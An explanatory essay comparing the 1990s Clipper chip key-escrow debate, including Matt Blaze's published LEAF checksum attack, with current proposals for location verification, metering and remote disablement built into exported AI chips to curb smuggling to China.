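# What the encryption backdoor debates teach about controls built into AI chips

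## What is being compared, and why now?

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run artificial intelligence systems in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022, and governments and researchers now propose building part of the enforcement into the product. A hardware-enabled mechanism verifies or enforces a rule about an AI chip through a function in the chip, its firmware or attached hardware. It might confirm that the chip is in the country its exporter named, or stop the chip from working when a permission expires.

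Critics compare these proposals with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. Clipper was an attempt at exceptional access, a built-in way for an authorised third party, usually a government, to read encrypted data without the user's help. It used key escrow, the storage of copies of decryption keys with third parties, and in this case the government held the copies. The plan failed, and security engineers have cited it as a warning ever since. Supporters of chip controls mostly agree that Clipper was a mistake, but they deny that a chip that reports its location repeats that mistake.

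### Keys, signatures and the rest

An encryption key is a number that a program uses to scramble or unscramble a message. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key, whether a thief or an official, can read what it protects. Longer keys are harder to guess because each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. In the 1990s, US rules let companies freely export products with 40-bit keys, which a single personal computer could find within days.

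A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The sender computes a short value from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key produced the value and that nobody has altered the message since. Signing a message does not hide its contents. Most of the chip proposals rely on signatures, so a thief who stole the private key could forge messages, but that key would not let them read anyone's data.

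Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. Manufacturers can update it to add functions to chips that customers already own. Many devices, including Apple's iPhones, accept only firmware that carries the maker's signature. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the iPhone example in arguing that hardware-enabled mechanisms are already ordinary technology.

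In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity or state that others can check. Typically the chip holds its own private key, computes a fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and signs that fingerprint. Google uses such a system to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

Tamper resistance is physical and logical protection against someone who holds the device. A designer might bury the key deep inside the chip, or add a sensor that erases the key when someone opens the case. CNAS concedes that commercial products do not usually aim to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. This matters a good deal for AI chips because a smuggler has that access.

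### The encryption debates in brief

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The Clinton administration announces the Clipper chip and tries to get manufacturers to adopt it. |
| 1996 | Having dropped Clipper, officials promote "key recovery": companies may export somewhat stronger encryption if they commit to building in a way for third parties to retrieve the keys. President Clinton also moves commercial encryption off the list of munitions. |
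| 2000 | The Commerce Department greatly simplifies the export of commercial and open-source encryption. |
| 2014 | Apple and Google redesign their phones so that the companies themselves cannot unlock them. Law enforcement officials object, and the debate revives. |
| 2016 | The FBI obtains a court order telling Apple to write software that would unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fights the order, and the FBI hires someone else to break in. |
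| 2017 | Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein calls for "responsible encryption", in which companies would hold the spare keys. |

Over those years, officials consistently wanted to be able to read messages or files when they had legal authority, and they kept looking for an arrangement that the public and the industry would tolerate. In the 1990s, they pursued this partly through export law, using licences to keep strong encryption off the world market. The argument about AI chips also begins with export law, but chips are physical objects that very few factories can make, whereas anyone could copy encryption software.

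### Why governments want controls on the chips

US export rules still apply to a chip after its first sale, but officials mostly lose track of it after that. CNAS found in 2024 that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who held a chip once it had gone abroad. Chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, described a chip passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to a customer, with an opportunity for smuggling at each step.

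Diversion means moving exported chips to a user or country that the export rules forbid. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to register, while the investigation needed to blacklist it can take years. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a cruder attempt, in which the shippers declared the servers as electric components and Malaysia seized them in October.

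CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown University centre where Feldgoise works, calls the diversion "indisputable" and its volume unknown. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published the best current estimate of that volume in April 2026, in *Diversion and resale*. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. The median represents about 466,000 physical chips and roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

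Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it compiled alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations might be false or overstated, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side. Epoch combined the two, giving more weight to the export side.

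The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch used a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. Two companies, the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the case list, and the Megaspeed entry is based on 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit in late 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A newer allegation in the same article would raise the total. A former Megaspeed executive reportedly helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how far these overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

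An older estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 still circulates. It comes from CNAS (2025), which drew on press reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. Its 90% interval ran from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's median for 2024 is close, at 169,000 chips, and its larger total comes mainly from adding 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch borrowed much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

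Customs records offer a check that depends on neither model. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, since they may classify goods or count re-exports differently, but this gap is very large. The case for acting on diversion does not depend on a precise number, because even the low end of Epoch's range is a serious amount.

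Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said that there was no evidence of diversion to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules and said it had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. He also said Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine some of the boxes when they inspected the data centres.

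So Nvidia no longer disputes the problem, but it still disputes the remedy. One alternative to tracking chips is to restrict more countries, as the Commerce Department has been doing. On 16 November 2026 it issued licensing requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Congress is meanwhile considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. Nvidia's trade association has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

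### Three functions

Proposals for "chip controls" cover at least three functions, which give quite different powers to whoever runs them, although people on both sides often speak of them as one thing.

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its exporter says it is. The usual proposal is to time how long the chip takes to send a signed reply to a server at a known position. The delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, so the server's operator learns roughly where the chip is.

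Compute metering counts the work a chip does, either to report it or to enforce a limit. A regulator might use it to detect unusually large training jobs. Metering exposes more of the owner's business than the chip's location does, although CNAS argues that a well-designed meter could report quantities without revealing code or data.

Remote disablement means stopping a chip from a distance. The operator could send a command or withhold an operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down. In one version that CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it computes, so the operator can both meter its use and disable it.

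The functions also address different problems. Much of the computing that worries US policymakers involves no smuggling. Chinese companies rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Grunewald described this in November 2026 as generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A location check on such a chip would find nothing wrong. Only the more intrusive functions, metering and disablement, could monitor or restrict what the customer does with it.

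Clipper gave officials access to the content of private conversations, which none of the three chip proposals requires. But part of the objection to Clipper was the more general one that a secret that opens every device will attract attackers. How serious this risk is depends on the proposal. An attacker who could forge location reports could hide smuggled chips, while one who could forge a shutdown command could halt a data centre.

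### The argument over Clipper

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, used Clipper as the main historical example in the company's case against hardware that could disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. He argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Clipper had created a central weakness for adversaries to exploit, that researchers had found fundamental flaws in it, and that the mere existence of government access had undermined users' confidence. He argued that a kill switch in a GPU would repeat these problems in machines that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to every remote function, and he considered optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's tracking feature,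 a different matter. He did not discuss location verification of chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an AI safety non-profit, replied in *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point defence of the bill of the same name. The paper draws three contrasts with Clipper. First, Clipper needed new cryptographic hardware, while a software update could add location checks to existing chips. Second, Clipper was designed to let officials read communications, while location software would have no access to the data or the computation. Third, Clipper was a government programme with a secret algorithm, while companies would run the location checks openly and notify the authorities only if there was credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

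The two documents mostly address different controls, since Reber attacked disablement and the Action Fund defended location checks. The Action Fund does say that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring one. A company could still build one, and a later law could still require it.

They also mean different things by "backdoor". Broadly, a backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund narrows this to access that is hidden and undocumented, which location software would not be. But the government announced Clipper's access, so Clipper would probably not count as a backdoor under that definition either. Reber's test is whether the user is in control, and the Action Fund claims that location software passes because the chip's owner would control it. But location checks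 are meant to catch smugglers, and in those cases the smuggler is the owner. If owners can turn the check off, smugglers will, and if they cannot, it is no longer the optional software that Reber was willing to accept.

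## How did the Clipper chip work, and where did it fail?

Clipper grew out of the TSD-3600, a device AT&T announced in 1992 that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard cipher with 56-bit keys, so a wiretap would have picked up nothing intelligible. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials worried that criminals would buy the device, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement for its encryption scheme, and AT&T agreed to switch. In return, the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new model, which cost over $1,000. AT&T recalled the old model.

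The replacement, the Clipper chip, encrypted calls with a cipher called Skipjack. Its 80-bit keys gave an attacker about 17 million times as many keys to try as DES. The NSA kept the cipher secret but let five outside experts examine it. In their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993), Brickell, Denning and colleagues found no significant risk that anyone would break it by trying keys in the next 30 to 40 years, and no sign of a shortcut. They added that its strength did not depend on secrecy. The secrecy protected the government's ability to wiretap, because anyone who knew the algorithm could build a phone that worked with Clipper phones but left out the government's access.

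A more advanced chip, Capstone, added key exchange and digital signatures for uses such as e-mail. The NSA put it on a plug-in computer card, code-named Tessera and later Fortezza. In February 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the design as a federal standard. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made its use voluntary for both government agencies and companies.

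### Three keys and a 128-bit field

The fullest public account of the system comes from two people who worked on it. Dorothy Denning was one of the five Skipjack reviewers, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. As Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, explain, each call involved three kinds of key:

- The session key encrypted the conversation. The two phones agreed on a new one at the start of each call and used it in both directions.
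- The unit key belonged permanently to one chip. It did not encrypt conversations, only a copy of the session key.
- The family key was the same in every chip that could talk to the others.

At the start of a call, each chip produced and sent a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), so that officials could recover the session key.

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
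| Session key, encrypted under the unit key | 80 bits | To give officials the key to the call |
| Chip identifier | 32 bits | To tell officials which unit key to ask for |
| Checksum | 16 bits | To let the receiving chip detect a false or damaged LEAF |

The chip then encrypted all three parts together under the family key. Anyone who wanted the session key therefore needed the family key to decrypt the outer layer and the unit key to decrypt the inner one.

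Two escrow agents, NIST and an office of the Treasury Department, each held one part of every chip's unit key. A workstation in a high-security facility split the keys while officers from both agents watched. For each chip, it generated a random unit key and a second random number of the same length, then combined them by exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, a unit key of 1011 and a random number of 0110 give 1101. One agent would receive 0110 and the other 1101, and combining them by exclusive-or returns 1011, the unit key.

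Each component alone is compatible with every possible unit key, so a thief who stole one would have learned nothing about the key. Cutting the key in half would have been much weaker, because each agent would have been missing only 40 bits, few enough for a personal computer to search.

The workstation encrypted the components with another key, to which both agents contributed, and wrote them to floppy disks. Officers carried the disks back in tamper-detecting packages and locked them in safes that took two people to open. If an agent had only one officer in the room and that officer had to step out, everyone left and locked the door.

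### From an intercepted call to a conversation

The procedure for a wiretap in mid-1994 had six steps:

1. Investigators take a court order to the telephone company, which routes the suspect's line to a monitoring site.
2. If the call appears to be encrypted, they pass it through a "Decrypt Processor", a personal computer with a special circuit board. This machine holds the family key, so it can open the outer layer of the LEAF and display the chip's identifier. It cannot yet read the session key.
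3. The investigators send the identifier to both escrow agents, with a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration and the serial number of their Decrypt Processor. A government lawyer confirms the authorisation.
4. Two officers from each agent carry the components to the monitoring site by hand, check the machine's serial number and load their disks.
5. The machine combines the components into the unit key, uses that to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call. One party's unit key is enough to hear both sides because they share a session key.
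6. By the time the court order expires, the investigators command the machine to erase the unit key, and each agent receives confirmation.

Once investigators had the unit key, they could decrypt the suspect's calls almost as they happened, along with earlier calls they had recorded while waiting for the key. Erasing the key in the last step mattered because it could decrypt every call the chip made, including calls after the court order expired. Denning and Smid wrote that the escrow agents had not yet released any keys for an actual case, and expected a later, automated version of the process to take no more than two hours from a valid request.

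### What the receiving chip could check

All of this relied on the suspect's own phone sending a genuine LEAF, and a suspect had a reason to send a false one. The designers therefore built the chip in the receiving phone so that it would not decrypt anything until it had received a LEAF that it accepted as valid.

However, the receiving chip could check only part of what it received. It could open the outer layer with the family key, and it had the session key, which both phones shared. It also had the initialisation vector, a starting value that the sender transmits with the encrypted message. But without the sender's unit key, it could not open the 80-bit part to check that it contained the right session key. It also could not confirm the identifier, because it had no independent information about which chip was calling. The designers could hardly have given every phone all the others'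 unit keys, because the escrow system existed to guard those keys.

The receiving chip could check only the LEAF's 16-bit checksum, because it could not decrypt the copy of the session key inside the LEAF. The sending chip calculated the checksum from the session key, the initialisation vector and the rest of the LEAF, and the receiving chip could repeat the calculation.

### Blaze's experiment

Blaze got the hardware from the NSA. After he and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, posted a sober summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him prototype Tessera cards and permission to publish whatever he found. The cards suited him better than the telephone because he could use a program on an ordinary computer to send data directly to the chip and read its responses.

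*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) first confirmed that the obvious tricks failed. The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session, one with the wrong initialisation vector, and one with a single bit changed. Blaze could not cut a valid checksum out of one LEAF and paste it into another, because encryption under the family key mixed all 128 bits together.

But the sender could guess a LEAF that the chip would accept. Decrypting a random 128-bit string with the family key produces another random string, whose 16-bit checksum has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of being correct. The sender could test guesses on his own card, without involving the other party, because every chip could check a LEAF.

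Each trial took about 38 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication between the computer and the card. An average search would take 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. The search could be split among several cards, and Blaze expected 60 of them to finish it in under 45 seconds. He also built a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background. Apart from a delay of 30 to 50 minutes, it worked just like a program that followed the rules. An official who opened one of its LEAFs would have found a correct checksum, but random bits in place of the identifier and the encrypted session key.

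A longer checksum would have made the search much harder. At the speed of Blaze's card, matching a 32-bit checksum would have taken about 5 years, and matching a 64-bit checksum about 22 billion years. Sixty cards would have cut the 32-bit search to about a month, and Blaze thought that more direct access to the chip might be faster by several orders of magnitude. Neither improvement would have made the 64-bit search practical.

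In a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, NIST explained why the checksum had only 16 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits, and the identifier had grown from 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could number their own chips. Companies had opposed any checksum, fearing that a field that had to arrive without errors would make the devices hard to use. They accepted one only if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits, which left 16 for the checksum. NIST added that the designers had fully understood this kind of attack from the start, so the short checksum was a knowing compromise.

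Blaze suggested leaving 16 bits of the encrypted session key out of the LEAF and using the space to double the length of the checksum. Officials would then have to search for the missing bits, which he thought would add at most a few seconds to each decryption.

### The government's reply

The *New York Times* reported the discovery on its front page before Blaze had formally published it. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, argued that the attack was too slow for telephone calls, quoting a search time of 28 minutes from Blaze's draft. In *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), Steve Bellovin shows that the draft's figure assumed half the correct number of trials, at 50 milliseconds each. Blaze's August version corrected the time to 42 minutes.

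The government was right about telephone calls, and Blaze agreed. The phones settled on a session key only when the call began, so a caller could not search for a valid LEAF in advance. Denning and Smid pointed out that AT&T's device had no outside connection for testing LEAFs and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. The government's argument is much weaker for e-mail and stored files, where a user might not notice a 42-minute delay, and the NSA intended the card for those uses. Most users would not have needed Blaze's skill either. He expected that someone would write the modified software once and others would download it.

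The government also promised a fix in which production cards would count faulty LEAFs and pause or lock up after too many. This would have stopped a simple search, but Blaze had already seen that an adversary who could inject noise into an innocent user's connection could corrupt the incoming LEAFs and lock the user's card. Slowing every check was no better. If each check took two seconds, one card would need about 36 hours to find a match, but 60 cards would need only about 36 minutes, and every honest user would wait longer to connect.

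NIST also argued that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a phone without escrow or a second layer of encryption. That was probably true, but it was an awkward defence because it meant conceding that people could easily evade the wiretapping system. The argument also left out what was new in Blaze's method. A second layer of encryption works only if both parties have it, but Blaze's program could exchange messages with an ordinary user who was following the rules and didn't know the LEAF was false.

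The checksum did little to stop two parties who were both willing to cheat. Blaze described how they could agree to leave out the LEAF, although investigators could notice that it was missing. A year later, Frankel and Yung (1995), in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, described how two cooperating users could evade escrow during a live call while appearing to comply. Their method worked whatever the size of the LEAF, and a limit on failed attempts would not have prevented it.

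### Who could exploit the flaw

Blaze's attack took access away only from officials with a warrant. It did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls, a point Blaze made in his paper and NIST quoted. A user who sent a false LEAF still had Skipjack's full protection and was, if anything, slightly safer, because an eavesdropper could no longer use the LEAF to get the session key.

Frankel and Yung found a flaw that could harm innocent users. They experimented with actual Clipper chips and showed that a LEAF did not prove which chip had encrypted a message. A criminal could attach an honest person's LEAF to criminal traffic, and the escrow agents might then release that person's unit key to the police. The police could then decrypt the honest person's calls, although the criminal still could not.

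Nvidia's post against kill switches describes the discovery differently, referring to fundamental flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". Blaze sent the chip data through its standard interface, without altering the chip or the secret code inside it. The only software anyone needed to modify was a program on the user's own computer. The user was the one breaking the rules, whereas "malicious parties" suggests hackers attacking the user.

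The word "fundamental" is at least arguable. At a 2016 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Session 3. Security Risks of Architectures for Enabling Government Access to Plaintext*, Blaze called the failures he had found comparatively minor and said they could be patched, but he also thought that some way around the escrow was probably inherent in the design. Nvidia's claim that Clipper created a central point of vulnerability is better supported, since stolen escrow keys could have exposed users' calls. That danger came from the escrow database, which Blaze's experiment did not involve.

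So Blaze's result is evidence that the person holding a device may get around a rule it is supposed to enforce. It is poor evidence that a control built into an AI chip would let hackers in. An exporter trying to catch a smuggler has much the same difficulty as the officials behind Clipper. Blaze observed that those officials took no active part in the call, so they could do little to protect their interests once the phones were in use. A location check differs because the exporter's server takes part each time. The server can verify the chip's signature with a public key, so it does not have to accept a message whose important part it cannot read.

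### Would a better Clipper have succeeded?

In his 2011 account, Blaze wrote that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sturdier mechanism. The government would still have had to protect a growing database of keys that every eavesdropper would want. Software was also beginning to provide encryption at almost no cost, while Clipper made it require expensive hardware again. Blaze made the same case in 2016 and added that splitting the keys between two agencies had not removed the danger of a central database.

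AT&T was the only company to produce a full product based on the system. Layten (1997), in *RE: Escrow agencies closed?*, reported on a cryptography mailing list that by April 1997 escrow had ended for the Fortezza cards and new firmware left out the LEAF. The government published Skipjack on 24 June 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) released an initial analysis by 2 July, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Five years earlier, the official reviewers had warned that publication would let people build compatible devices without the government's access, but by 1998 there was no escrow system left to protect. NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete in October 2015.

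## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

Unlike Clipper, ping-based location verification involves the enforcer in every exchange, through a trusted computer that researchers call a landmark server. The server's operator knows where it is and measures how long the chip takes to respond. The response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

### Timing a signed reply

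Each check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its own private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and verifies the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

A valid signature shows that the reply came from the right chip, provided nobody has extracted the chip's private key. The challenge has to be unpredictable because otherwise a smuggler could have the chip sign challenges in advance. An accomplice next to the landmark could then send back the stored replies almost instantly while the chip was in another country.

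The limit on distance comes from a short formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 1 millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 km in total, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km.

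Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, faster than signals in fibre, so someone with a chain of microwave links could send a reply sooner than by cable. An operator worried about this would use the higher speed and take a 1-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 150 km.

Network congestion, indirect routes and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler can add more delay, but cannot make the reply arrive faster than a signal can cover the distance. Erich Grunewald, interviewed in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip by fibre takes at least 19 milliseconds. A chip that answers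 a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds cannot be in China. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in China or in Malaysia on a bad connection.

### Why GPS is unsuitable

GPS can fix a position to within 3 to 100 metres, far more precisely than a ping. But the device calculates its own position from satellite signals and then reports the result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking those signals at as little as $200. A chip that received fake signals would put a valid signature on a false position. Real signals also have trouble getting through data centre walls.

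IAPS has similar doubts about methods that infer a position from nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi transmitters or internet addresses. These can locate a chip to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but they rely on infrastructure that is easy to manipulate and would typically require at least an antenna on the chip. Timing a chip's reply probably needs no new hardware, because advanced AI chips already contain the keys to sign it.

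### What limits the precision

The formula measures the length of the signal's route, which may be much longer than the distance on a map. Suppose a chip is 50 km from a landmark, but the network sends traffic through an exchange 400 km from both. The signal travels 800 km each way, so the round trip takes at least 8 milliseconds, and the server can only conclude that the chip is within 800 km. A landmark with a more direct connection would give a much tighter limit.

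Using several landmarks also helps. The reply time to each landmark places the chip within a circle around it, so the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies data centres near the borders of restricted countries as needing unusually high accuracy. If the border is 50 km from the landmark, even a chip that replies in 1 millisecond could be on the wrong side.

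IAPS estimates that timing methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. That is too imprecise to find a particular building, but often precise enough to show that a chip is outside China. IAPS recommends adding this simpler anti-smuggling check to chips as soon as possible, but considers finding a chip anywhere in the world an unsolved problem.

An operator can also get a sharper estimate by assuming that data travels at the typical speed of the local internet, which is slower than light in fibre. But the chip is then no longer guaranteed to be within the estimated distance. If the operator assumes half the speed of light in fibre, a 10-millisecond reply suggests a distance of 500 km, but a smuggler with a direct private line could produce the same reply from 1,000 km away. IAPS warns specifically about dark fibre, which is installed but unused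 cable that a company can lease for its own use. It is safer to assume the maximum speed and build more landmarks.

The landmarks also need protection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements directly. The paper recommends dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely, together with a central registry of where each chip should be.

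Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the timing check has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia is developing its own. When Congress first considered location checks, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without its context. The first claim looks weaker now, although a prototype doesn't show that the check would work worldwide. The second still holds, because a Chinese company may be remotely using a server in an approved country.

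### How the alternatives compare

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared timing with other methods in their September 2026 study for CSET, using four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise listed the five categories they reviewed in his interview with Tavenner. One of them, geolocation, includes GPS, network-based methods and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also did on verifiability or accuracy.

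Avellar and Grunewald rated many of the same methods for effectiveness, and mostly agreed:

| Method | How it works | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the data centre and check the chips | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | Falls short | High |
| Video inspection | Inspectors view the data centre remotely | Falls short | Medium |
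| Inventory tools | Software keeps track of equipment | Falls short | Not rated |
| GPS | The chip calculates its position from satellite signals | Falls short | Not rated |
| Network-based location | The system infers a position from nearby networks | Falls short | Not rated |
| Ping-based verification | A server times the chip's signed reply | Meets all four criteria | High |

They disagree about mail-in inspections. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the Commerce Department would pick chips at random and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner who had moved the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. But Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could send a replica or move the serial number to a different chip, so the office would need staff who could spot a fake.

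Even an in-person inspection can fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro, who allegedly shipped servers to China and set up non-working replicas for the inspectors to find. The replicas had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity by signing a cryptographic challenge, which a replica could not have done.

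The CSET team compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise said in the Tavenner interview that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. As far as the model's assumptions hold, this is strong evidence for choosing pings over inspections, but it doesn't show whether either method is worth its cost.

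CSET thinks location verification would improve enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that it has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs might deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know exactly how much.

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check would miss diversion during shipping or storage. A smuggler could also keep the chips disconnected from the landmarks after installing them. The registry would then show that certain chips had stopped replying, which is suspicious, but investigators could not use the timing method to find them. Investigators would have to visit the last known address or question the buyer.

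CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads. It advises the government to let each company choose a method that meets the four criteria at first, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs and verifying that it is there, even after several resales. This could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules. In each case, the study recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

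### What it would cost

CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". The 2024 IAPS paper sounds much more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, says that estimate assumed a network of "several dozen" landmark servers.

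If "several dozen" means 36 servers and "several years" means three, $1 million comes to about $9,300 per server per year, assuming none of it goes to writing and testing the firmware. That might pay for ordinary rented servers, but it leaves little for protecting them or for staff to investigate late replies.

Avellar and Grunewald give a higher estimate: under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. With the same 36 servers, the network would cost about $69,000 to $347,000 per server per year. They attribute these figures to the 2024 IAPS paper, although its summary gives the much lower total. They also rely on the same institute's research, so their estimate is not an independent check.

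Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each estimate includes. IAPS priced a technical mechanism, while CSET recommends an enforcement programme. Even if the mechanism is software, that programme also has to cover the cost of tracking each chip through its resales, running the reporting system under certification and sending inspectors when a reply looks wrong.

The government would bear little of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version of the bill would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees. It also estimates that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant mandate. That estimate covers only companies that would have to provide information but do not need an export licence.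 It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on location checks, because new licence conditions do not legally count as mandates.

Even the highest of these figures, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the trade a landmark network would help police. It is about the value of a single shipment of AI servers, worth $12.2 million, that Malaysia seized in October. The number of chips the network would help recover or keep out of China is more uncertain than its cost.

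### What the Chip Security Act would require

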